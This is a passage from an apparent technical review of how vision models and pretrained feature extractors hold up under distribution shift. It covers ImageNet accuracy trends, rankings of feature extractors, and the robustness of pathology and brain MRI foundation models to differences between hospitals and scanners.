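Much of the evidence for a linear trend between reference and shifted accuracy comes from ImageNet models. Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 models trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness, from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNet. The r² of a line, which is 1 if every point lies exactly on it, was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. The categories in the set with the poorest fit matched ImageNet's badly. Models with better architectures had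 higher reference and shifted accuracy but still followed the same lines.

Among models more accurate than a standard ResNet-50, which scores 76% on ImageNet, the main ones above the line were trained on much more data. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. A very large dataset doesn't guarantee effective robustness, however. Of two networks trained on the same Google dataset of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.23 points below it. The two also differed in architecture and training method, so this comparison can't explain why only one was above the line.

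A model can also rise above the line without becoming more accurate on the shifted data. One video test counts a model as correct only if it is right on every frame in a short stretch of similar frames. Models trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other, but their accuracy on this test was on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of the same networks without adversarial training.

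Miller and colleagues found similar lines on several other datasets, but the trend is not universal. On ImageNet-A, the points form a bend instead of a line because the dataset's creators chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance, and accuracy climbs steeply among better models. Sanyal and colleagues' work on noisy data, described earlier, shows that the trend can even reverse.

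### Do the best feature extractors stay best?

Goldblum, Souri and colleagues compared publicly available feature extractors in more than 1,500 training runs in *Battle of the Backbones*. For each test, they calculated how many standard deviations each extractor scored above or below the average, then combined these scores into rankings. The shifted classification tests included drawings, new photographs and a change from computer-generated to real images. In the shifted detection test, a network trained to find cars in video game scenes had to find them in real streets.

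| Task | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | SwinV2, ImageNet-21k | CLIP, LAION | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k |
| Classification under shift | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | SwinV2, ImageNet-21k | CLIP, LAION |
| Object detection | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | SwinV2, ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt, ImageNet |
| Object detection under shift | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Small ConvNeXt, ImageNet | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k |

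ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and SwinV2 is a transformer. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14.2 million images. The top three extractors for classification were the same with and without a distribution shift, though in a different order. These rankings use accuracy rather than effective robustness, so they don't show that the top extractors lose less accuracy under a shift.

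The detection results changed more. ConvNeXt pretrained on ordinary ImageNet overtook the same architecture pretrained on the larger dataset when the shift was from video game images to real street images. This was only one shift, but it is another case where more pretraining data did not help.

The rankings may also be misleading about training objectives. Networks pretrained with labels led most tasks, but Goldblum and colleagues attribute this mainly to their larger pretraining datasets. When they compared extractors pretrained on similar amounts of data, those trained without labels or with captions did better at classification, with and without a shift. They excluded almost all very large networks and warn that the order may change at larger sizes.

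In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison by including several pretrained versions of the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks with various methods, producing 1,330 models. The table gives results for five of the seven networks with ordinary training and standard data augmentation. The scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, accuracy in the lowest-scoring world region for satellite images, and average accuracy at a new hospital for microscope images of tissue.

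| Network | Pretraining | Waterbirds | Satellite images | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, labels | 76.3% | 34.5% | 90.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, contrastive learning without labels | 84.7% | 36.2% | 89.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, filling in hidden parts of images | 81.7% | 39.1% | 93.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 88.5% | 37.9% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, labels | 80.7% | 34.9% | 85.5% |

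The first three networks share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, so the differences between them come mainly from the training objective and the settings used with it. Contrastive learning was best on Waterbirds, and filling in hidden parts was best on the other two datasets. Using the larger dataset with labels improved all three scores, by 12.2 points on Waterbirds and by 3.4 and 3.8 points on the other two.

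Liu, Xu and colleagues sampled the Waterbirds training pictures so that each combination of bird and background appeared equally often. This removes most of the benefit of relying on the background, so good pretrained features can help more. That may explain why their result seems to conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pretraining gives little protection against a spurious feature in the fine-tuning data.

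Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models themselves to compare 19 methods under controlled shifts. The methods included data augmentation, algorithms designed to generalise across domains, and pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining did best on average when some kinds of input were rare in training, and it was among the best when they were absent. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, the best method used a generative network to alter the misleading attribute in the training images.

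No method was best in every case. Four of the six datasets contained simple objects, many of them computer-generated, and much of the benefit of pretraining came from these four. Pretraining did not always help on the two realistic datasets, which contained camera-trap photographs and the same kind of tissue images. The tissue result agrees with Liu, Xu and colleagues' results, since Wiles and colleagues used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, which had the lowest score in the table. The camera-trap result is harder to reconcile with Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that ImageNet pretraining clearly improves effective robustness on camera-trap photographs. The two studies used different measures and constructed the test differently, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

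Even the choice of label can change the result. On one set of coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape.

### When a mild shift becomes a stronger one

Most of these comparisons test each shift at a single strength. Li and colleagues tested whether the ranking holds as a shift gets stronger. They added ten levels of random noise to pictures of handwritten digits, trained many networks on clean pictures and the mildest noise, and tested them at every level. They used ordinary training and more than 20 algorithms designed to improve generalisation. The table gives average accuracy for the three best models from each method at level 4.

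| Network | Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Small network | CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network | Mixup (blends pairs of training pictures) | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

The two ResNet-50 methods scored almost the same at level 4 but were more than 20 points apart at level 6, so a test at level 4 alone would have missed the difference. For the small network, the method that was slightly better at level 4 was clearly worse at levels 5 and 6. Using a larger network didn't remove this problem, and it changed which methods worked. With a ResNet-50, Mixup scored 85.4% at level 4, well below ordinary training.

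Li and colleagues suggest that networks with similar accuracy can rely on different features. Their visualisations of a few examples suggest that an ordinarily trained network used small local details, while one trained with CAD used the overall shape of the digit. Local details still identify a digit under mild noise, but above some noise level they become unreliable and accuracy falls quickly. Tests below that level don't reveal this drop.

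Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one either. Li and colleagues found that training on clean and very noisy digits made networks robust to all the milder noise. But when they trained networks on upright and strongly rotated digits, accuracy on slightly rotated digits could fall below that of networks trained only on upright ones.

The noisy digits also show that CLIP's weakness under rare shifts can be large. Linear probes on CLIP features recognised clean digits as well as networks trained from scratch, but at the mildest level of noise, CLIP with a ResNet-50 dropped over 40 points more than they did. The pretrained networks performed much better under rotation, which Li and colleagues describe as a more common shift. They were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch under mild rotation and much better under strong rotation.

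ImageNet-pretrained networks were also generally more robust than CLIP on photographs of birds with added noise or reduced resolution. But the photographs came from ImageNet, so those networks had already learned to distinguish these species during pretraining. This gives them an advantage that may be unrelated to how well they handle noise or blur.

### Everyday edits to images

Noisy digits are an artificial test, but ordinary software also changes images, for example by compressing them. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models with nine kinds of edit: JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast, defocus and glass blur, elastic distortion, simulated fog and frost, and random noise.

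They measured how much each edit moves an image's feature vector, after scaling all vectors to length 1. One measure uses the two versions of the image whose vectors point in the most different directions:

cosine measure = (1 − smallest cosine between any two versions) / 2

A second measure, half the largest distance between two vectors, is the square root of the first, so it adds no information. The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all the versions. It is 0 if the edit never changes the vector and can be at most 1. These measures resemble Nern and colleagues' sensitivity score, but they use ordinary edits instead of the worst change an attacker could make.

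No pretraining method was best for every edit. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for a DINOv2 model and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same architecture and size, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger CLIP models were generally more sensitive than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was less sensitive. Among the CLIP models, transformers were consistently less sensitive than ResNets of similar size.

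The next table gives the effect of some of these edits on ImageNet accuracy.

| Edit | CLIP, zero-shot | DINOv2, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues call the models generally non-robust, which seems rather strong for these results. On ImageNet, six of the nine edits lowered CLIP's accuracy by less than five points, and none lowered DINOv2's by as much as five. The losses were larger on a dataset of food photographs, where frost lowered accuracy by 12.7 points for CLIP and 9.1 for DINOv2. DINOv2's smaller losses can't be attributed to its pretraining, because the DINOv2 network was also larger and had a classifier trained on labelled images.

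Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as DivergenceRadius rose, so a team that had some labelled images to fit the line could use the radius to estimate how much an edit will lower accuracy. The study appeared in 2026, but CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, so its figures may not apply to newer feature extractors such as DINOv3.

### Predicting failure from the features

It would be more useful to predict failure before seeing any shifted data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for warning signs in how a network arranges its reference images. They treat the feature vectors of each class as a cloud of points and ask how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Their measure of difficulty is N, the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly reduce the features and still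 have at least an even chance of separating the classes:

N = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)]

P is the number of classes, and R is the spread of a cloud relative to its centre. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, with more weight on the points that matter for separating the classes. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than is useful. Chou and colleagues found that networks with low D and low Ψ tended to do badly on new tasks.

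A released RegNet illustrates this. Its older weights have D = 11.06 and Ψ = 0.933, and its newer weights have D = 8.60 and Ψ = 0.909. If R were 1 for both, separating two classes would take about 11.9 dimensions with the older weights and 9.5 with the newer ones. The newer weights also have higher ImageNet accuracy (80.88%, compared with 77.95%). But linear probes identified aircraft types with only 25.86% accuracy using the newer weights, compared with 42.75% using the older ones. Chou and colleagues suggest that the newer weights are too specialised, having discarded variation that is unnecessary for classifying ImageNet but necessary for other tasks.

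They first found the pattern in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, then tested it on 20 architectures from the PyTorch software library. Each had an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, both markers pointed to the same set, and that set did better on nine other datasets in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, although that figure appears to cover all 20 architectures.

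The markers' 73% accuracy is only modestly better than that of always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers themselves favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Their accuracy also varied by type of architecture. They were right in 58 of 72 comparisons for the eight RegNets, but in only 12 of 27 for the three vision transformers.

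The tests also use new classes, with a linear probe trained on labelled examples of them. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes but corrupted the images, ordinary reference accuracy was the best predictor, as the linear trend would suggest. The markers are therefore evidence about which features transfer to a new task, not about whether a finished classifier will stay accurate when conditions change.

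Other methods predict a classifier's accuracy from unlabeled shifted images. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The models included 109 downloaded ImageNet networks, and many of the others started from pretrained weights. Yu and colleagues measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a method ranks the models correctly and −1 when it reverses the order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

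The table gives results for two of the more successful methods. One counts the images on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold learned from reference data. The other is based on how often different models agree.

| Shifted data | Confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
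| Camera traps at new locations | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |

Predicting how models rank on ImageNetV2 is not very valuable, since reference accuracy already predicts the ranking almost perfectly. The methods were least reliable on groups that break a spurious correlation. Some methods' predictions even had a strong negative correlation with actual performance, including one of −0.922 on CelebA. Yu and colleagues suggest that models confidently label blond men as not blond, which causes errors in any method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy.

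Nine of the ten methods were effective under the natural shift in NICO++, whose photographs vary in background and setting. Yu and colleagues suggest that this shift mainly changes how the images look, not how their appearance relates to the label. The failures largely disappeared when they tested the methods on one category at a time in a dataset without a strong spurious correlation. A team that suspects a spurious feature therefore can't rely on unlabelled images alone, and would do better to label some examples that break the correlation.

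## Frozen features tested on new hospitals and scanners

Medical images allow clearer tests of spurious features, because the datasets often record which hospital each image came from. Laboratories prepare and stain tissue differently, and scanners produce images that differ in colour and sharpness, so a network can learn to recognise a hospital from its images. Some researchers have scanned the same piece of tissue on several machines, which changes the image but not the disease. Most of these tests use frozen features, because expert labels are expensive and a linear probe needs far fewer of them than training a new network does.

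### Do features group tissue by disease or by hospital?

Pathology foundation models are networks pretrained on scans of the stained tissue slides that pathologists examine under a microscope. They turn small patches of a slide into feature vectors. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches covered five types of cancer and came from five medical centres, with at least three centres represented for each type.

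For every patch, de Jong and colleagues found its 50 nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar feature vectors. They then added up two counts over all the patches and divided one by the other:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

An index above 1 means that the features group patches more by cancer type than by centre. Suppose a breast cancer patch has these ten nearest neighbours:

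| | Same cancer type | Different cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| Same centre | 2 | 4 |
| Different centre | 1 | 3 |

Three neighbours share its cancer type and six share its centre, so this patch alone would give an index of 3/6, or 0.5.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow each scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon 0.84. Phikon-v2, the successor to Phikon, scored 0.74.

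Linear classifiers trained on the frozen features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy on both, so its success with cancer types might depend partly on recognising centres. De Jong and colleagues doubt that this success would carry over to a new hospital.

De Jong and colleagues also traced the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common cancer type among a patch's neighbours, so the neighbours that caused each error can be identified. They used breast and colon cancer, which both had patches from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours causing errors would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours. De Jong and colleagues call the ones from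 the patch's own centre same-centre confounders.

A linear classifier could in principle ignore the parts of the features that identify the centre, but it also tended to misclassify the patches that the other classifier got wrong because of same-centre neighbours. This is weaker evidence, since some of those patches may simply be hard to classify.

### A larger benchmark with a different index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the comparison to 20 models with a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres. PathoROB uses a different robustness index. It ignores neighbours that share both the class and the centre, or neither, because they don't show which of the two brought the patches together:

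PathoROB index = same class, different centre / (same class, different centre + different class, same centre)

For the breast cancer patch above, this gives 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, where the original formula gave 0.5. The PathoROB index runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when class and centre have equal influence. The original index has no upper limit and is 1 when their influence is equal. A score of 0.8 therefore means that class has more influence than centre on the PathoROB index, but less on the original one. The number of neighbours also varies between papers. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), for example, uses the original formula with 25 neighbours instead of 50. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the formula, number of neighbours and dataset match.

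*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the PathoROB results, in which 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models pretrained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. The amount of data may not be the cause, since these models may also have learned from more hospitals.

Kömen and colleagues also tried to repair the less robust models without retraining them. Stain normalisation recolours the images so that slides from different laboratories look alike, and batch correction adjusts the feature vectors to reduce differences between centres. These repairs and the use of more robust models considerably reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that performance still dropped across centres even when stain normalisation and batch correction were combined. The journal version of Kömen and colleagues' paper, *Towards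 robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), tests the models' predictions for whole slides as well as single patches, and how well the models retrieve and group similar cases.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the stains and scanners used for slides of soft tissue tumours, then tested seven models. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the PathoROB results, because a classifier can learn to ignore staining differences if its training data include them, even when those differences strongly affect the features.

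### Finding the vulnerable patches

The PathoROB index is an average over a whole dataset, and some patches may contribute nothing to it. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured how many patches contribute on Camelyon, a benchmark of lymph node patches with and without cancer. With the 11 neighbours that PathoROB's procedure selects for this benchmark, only 10% to 46% of patches had any neighbour that counted towards the index. The rest had only neighbours that matched them in both tissue and centre, or in neither. The contributing patches also differed from model to model, so the models' scores were not all based on the same patches.

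Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that every patch has. They look as far out as necessary to find two sets of neighbours and calculate

margin = (D − S) / (D + S)

S is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from other centres, and D is the average distance to the five nearest patches with a different class from the same centre. If S is 0.2 and D is 0.3, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.2. A negative margin means that patches with a different class from the same centre are closer than patches with the same class from other centres.

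On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and 13 of the 20 models had a positive median. Despite their equal medians, Virchow2 had a margin of zero or less on 12.9% of patches and CONCH on 22.5%. For Hibou-L, the share was 99.3%. Even the best models had a negative average margin on their worst tenth of patches, on Camelyon and the other two patch benchmarks.

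Accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. A nearest-neighbour classifier using features from any of the pathology models separated tumour from normal tissue on Camelyon with 93% to 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class).

Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin matters for a trained classifier by training linear probes on data in which the centre predicted the tissue class more and more reliably. Probes on features with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.93 on centres from the training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 on new centres. The PathoROB index predicted the losses on familiar centres about as well, so the margin's main advantage is that it can identify vulnerable patches. It still requires a label for the suspected cause, such as the centre, so it can't reveal a misleading feature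 that nobody has recorded.

The rankings also show no simple link between robustness and pretraining data. Midnight-12k, pretrained only on TCGA slides, ranked first on two of the three benchmarks and seventh on Camelyon. One of the benchmarks it led used TCGA slides, so its pretraining may have helped there, but Phikon was also pretrained on TCGA slides and ranked near the bottom. A version of DINOv2 pretrained on ordinary images had a median margin of 0.05 on Camelyon, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology models. However, it was slightly worse than all 20 at recognising tumours, with a balanced accuracy of 91.9%.

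Models that produce one vector for a whole slide have the same weakness. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, and only PRISM had a positive median margin. On a larger set with six cancer grades, all four had negative median margins.

### Training the features to ignore scanners

Stain normalisation and batch correction leave the pretrained network unchanged. Another option is to fine-tune the feature extractor so that its features vary less with scanner or stain, then freeze it again for other tasks. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar method, SPECTRA, which improved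 all seven models it was applied to. The table shows the PathoROB index for five models that both papers tested.

| Model | Before, Filiot and colleagues | After | Before, SPECTRA | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.470 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.757 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.759 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.800 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

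*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a full fine-tuning method, SPECTRA. It uses PLISM, a public dataset of 46 human tissue types prepared with 13 staining protocols and imaged on seven scanners. Software has aligned the 91 resulting slides, so each of 16,278 locations appears once in every combination of stain and scanner. SPECTRA takes a patch from one combination and trains the network to pick out the same location among 900 patches from another. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the network has to recognise the tissue to find the match.

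SPECTRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions that make up less than 5% of the network's parameters. In a test with stains or scanners absent from training, the models found the matching location across scanners at least 99.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% to 97.8% before this training. The locations had appeared in training, so the test measures robustness to new stains or scanners on familiar tissue.

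Robustness improved, but on PathoROB's TCGA data, the share of neighbours with the same biological class fell by 0.010 to 0.030 for every model. Several models also became less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. However, every model improved on average at predicting gene activity from tissue images and at classifying whole slides. PathoROB results determined when fine-tuning stopped, so the gains on PathoROB may be somewhat inflated.

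Filiot and colleagues say they observed no trade-off with their method, and their average results support this. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score over 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. But they acknowledge that a few models did slightly worse on individual benchmarks. Their headline figure, a 43% improvement in performance, is based on changes in the models' leaderboard ranks and looks much larger than the changes in scores. The method is also not easy to check. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not published the training data, the loss or the code.

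Before fine-tuning, an algorithm that grouped Phikon-v2's Camelyon features by similarity found groups that partly matched the five hospitals and were unrelated to cancer. After fine-tuning, the groups largely matched the presence of cancer and no longer matched the hospitals, although none of the fine-tuning data came from those hospitals.

Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting H-optimus-0's final features can remove only part of the effect of changing scanners. A change of scanner seemed to move the features by roughly the same amount in the same direction for every patch, so subtracting that shift could help. But the fine-tuned network could match tissue across scanners about eight layers earlier than the original, and its final layer did so more accurately.

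### Why features fail on a new brain MRI dataset

*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) tested whether frozen features of brain scans fail on new datasets only because each new dataset shifts all the features by a fixed amount, which a simple correction would fix. The study used 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets, which covered brain tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative diseases and healthy people.

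The task was to identify an image's MRI sequence (T1, T1c, T2 or FLAIR), the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright or dark. Every dataset records the sequence, whereas few share the disease labels that a diagnostic task would need. The sequence is also easy to recognise, so a failure on new data is probably not because the features lack the information.

Luu and Tuchinov trained a linear probe on 16 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy. The last two columns show averages over the ten datasets with more than one sequence.

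| Features | Pretraining | Identifying the dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | None | 92% | 85% | 44% |
| Untrained network | None | 94% | 93% | 49% |
| MedicalNet | MRI and CT, with labels | 94% | 89% | 44% |
| SwinUNETR | CT | 91% | 91% | 47% |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| BrainFM | Brain MRI with synthetic changes | 93% | 93% | 55% |
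| SAM-Med3D | About 22,000 CT and MRI scans | 94% | 93% | 69% |
| 3DINO | About 100,000 MRI, CT and PET scans | 95% | 97% | 72% |

Every representation, even the untrained network's, did well within a dataset, but accuracy fell by at least 24 points on a new dataset. Luu and Tuchinov considered three explanations.

The dataset can be identified from the features, but this does not explain the failure, because 3DINO's features were the best for identifying the dataset and also the best for recognising the sequence in a new dataset. 3DINO with random weights was worse at both.

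The pathology results seem to disagree with Luu and Tuchinov's. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found that the more accurately a classifier could identify the centre from a model's features, the lower the model's median margin was (rank correlation −0.94). But their classifier used nearest neighbours, as the margin does, while Luu and Tuchinov used a linear probe. A linear probe can identify the dataset from a few directions in feature space that have little effect on which scans are neighbours. When Luu and Tuchinov also examined neighbours, 3DINO was the only representation in which a scan's neighbours shared its sequence (89%) at least as often as its dataset (87%). For MedicalNet, the figures were 77% for sequence and 86% for dataset.

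Centring, which subtracts each dataset's average vector from its features, did not significantly change accuracy on new datasets for any representation. Luu and Tuchinov used it to test whether each dataset's features had shifted as a whole. The result was the same with an ordinary average and with one that gives every sequence equal weight, which they tried in case the averages differed only because the datasets contained different mixes of sequences.

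**The sequences differ along different directions in each dataset.** In an invented example with two features, suppose the T1 and T2 scans have these average vectors:

| Dataset | T1 | T2 | Centre | T2 minus centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Moved dataset | (5, 4) | (7, 4) | (6, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Rotated dataset | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |

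A probe trained on the first dataset can label a scan T2 if its first feature is above 2. In the moved dataset, it would label both averages T2. Centring fixes this, because T2 scans then have a positive first feature in both datasets. In the rotated dataset, T1 and T2 have the same first feature with or without centring. The second feature still distinguishes them, but the probe was trained to use the first.

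Direction consistency measures how well a new dataset agrees with the training datasets. For each dataset d and sequence m, Luu and Tuchinov calculate the offset o(d, m), which is the average vector for that sequence minus the dataset's centre. The consistency of a new dataset h is

C(h) = average over sequences m of cos(o(h, m), average of o(d, m) over the training datasets d)

C is 1 for the moved dataset above, whose offsets point the same way as in training, and 0 for the rotated dataset, whose offsets are perpendicular to the training offsets.

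Luu and Tuchinov calculated the consistency score for the eight representations and three additional controls on each of the ten datasets with several sequences. Consistency correlated positively with accuracy (rank correlation 0.60 over the 110 pairs). Average consistency was 0.11 to 0.21 for the four feature sets in the table's top rows, compared with 0.45 for 3DINO and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D.

Some correlation with accuracy is unavoidable because the score uses the new dataset's labels. Luu and Tuchinov therefore tried two versions that don't use those labels. The first compares the training datasets only with each other, and its ranking of the 11 representations had a correlation of 0.69 with their ranking by accuracy on new datasets. The second groups a new dataset's unlabelled scans by similarity and compares the groups' offsets with those from training. Its average correlation with accuracy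 across datasets was 0.37, which is modest but higher than the 0.01 for the method from *ODP-Bench* that counts confident predictions.

Consistent directions alone do not ensure accuracy on new datasets. BrainIAC had a consistency of 0.46, about the same as 3DINO's, but only 50% accuracy on new datasets. Its offsets pointed the same way in different datasets but were small compared with the variation among scans of the same sequence.

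### Why erasing the dataset also erases content

Researchers often try to solve this kind of problem by removing whatever identifies the dataset. Luu and Tuchinov tested four standard methods. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to identify the dataset and removes the directions it uses. LEACE calculates which directions to remove in one step, while changing the features as little as possible. CORAL gives the datasets the same average vector and pattern of variation. The adversarial method trains a small network to transform the features so that a second network can't identify the dataset. The table shows accuracy on new datasets for three of the eight representations.

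| Features | Before | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainFM | 55% | 57% | 54% | 48% | 50% |
| SAM-Med3D | 69% | 67% | 63% | 57% | 54% |
| 3DINO | 72% | 72% | 70% | 66% | 51% |

None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved accuracy, and seven of them significantly reduced it. LEACE lowered the accuracy of identifying the dataset from 84–95% to 3–26% for the seven networks, so the methods did not fail because they were too weak.

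Luu and Tuchinov attribute the failure to the inconsistent directions. In the invented example, once the datasets are centred, only the rotated one varies along the second feature, so a scan with a value far from zero on that feature must come from that dataset. Removing the feature hides the scan's origin, but it also removes the only difference between that dataset's T1 and T2 scans. In the real datasets, LEACE lowered accuracy at recognising the sequence by 14 to 24 points, even on the data it was fitted to. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most five points.

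The overlap between dataset and sequence probably also contributed. Seven of the 17 datasets contain only one sequence, so anyone who knows that a scan comes from one of them also knows its sequence. Methods that hide the dataset would therefore remove some information about the sequence, even if the sequence's directions were consistent. De Jong and colleagues expected a similar problem in pathology because hospitals treat different groups of patients, so the features that identify a hospital are likely to overlap with those that describe disease.

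Alignment can still help when the features have shifted as a whole. Luu and Tuchinov repeated the test with patients' sex, which ten datasets record. Accuracy on new datasets was only 51% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the image statistics, centring raised accuracy from 51% to 61%, and CORAL raised it to 65%. LEACE did not help with any representation. A team could therefore try centring first on labelled datasets to see whether a more complicated alignment is likely to be worthwhile.

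Correcting the features afterwards looks more effective in one pathology study. In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho transformed the features of eight pathology models, which made all eight robust by the robustness index, made the site harder to identify and improved tissue classification. This does not directly contradict the brain MRI result, because Luu and Tuchinov tested different methods on different data. The improvement in tissue classification was also measured on public datasets, so it remains unclear how well the transformed features would work at a hospital that contributed no data to the transformation.

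Images of the same patient or tissue from different scanners show which changes come from the scanner alone, and SPECTRA relies on this information. Luu and Tuchinov cite *FEATMAP* (2026) as a case where paired scans of the same people let researchers correct features after pretraining. Public MRI datasets usually have no people in common, so scans can't be paired across them. For these datasets, Luu and Tuchinov recommend adapting the feature extractor with some labelled scans from the new source.

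### Broad or brain-specific pretraining

SAM-Med3D and 3DINO, which were pretrained on scans of many organs, did better than the untrained network on all ten datasets of new brain scans. BrainIAC and BrainFM, which were pretrained on brain scans, did not do significantly better than the untrained network. 3DINO learned without labels, whereas SAM-Med3D learned to outline structures that a user points to, so Luu and Tuchinov think that the variety of the pretraining data mattered more than the training method. A network trained on scans from many scanners and protocols may have to represent contrast in a way that works for all of them.

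They tested several other explanations:

- **Architecture.** 3DINO's network with random weights had an accuracy of only 50%, so its design does not account for its 72%.
- **Brightness scaling.** 3DINO scales an image's brightness differently from most of the other networks. Giving it the more common scaling lowered its accuracy to 62%, and giving MedicalNet 3DINO's scaling raised MedicalNet's from 44% to 60%. Part of the difference therefore came from preparing the images, but 3DINO still did better than the untrained network.
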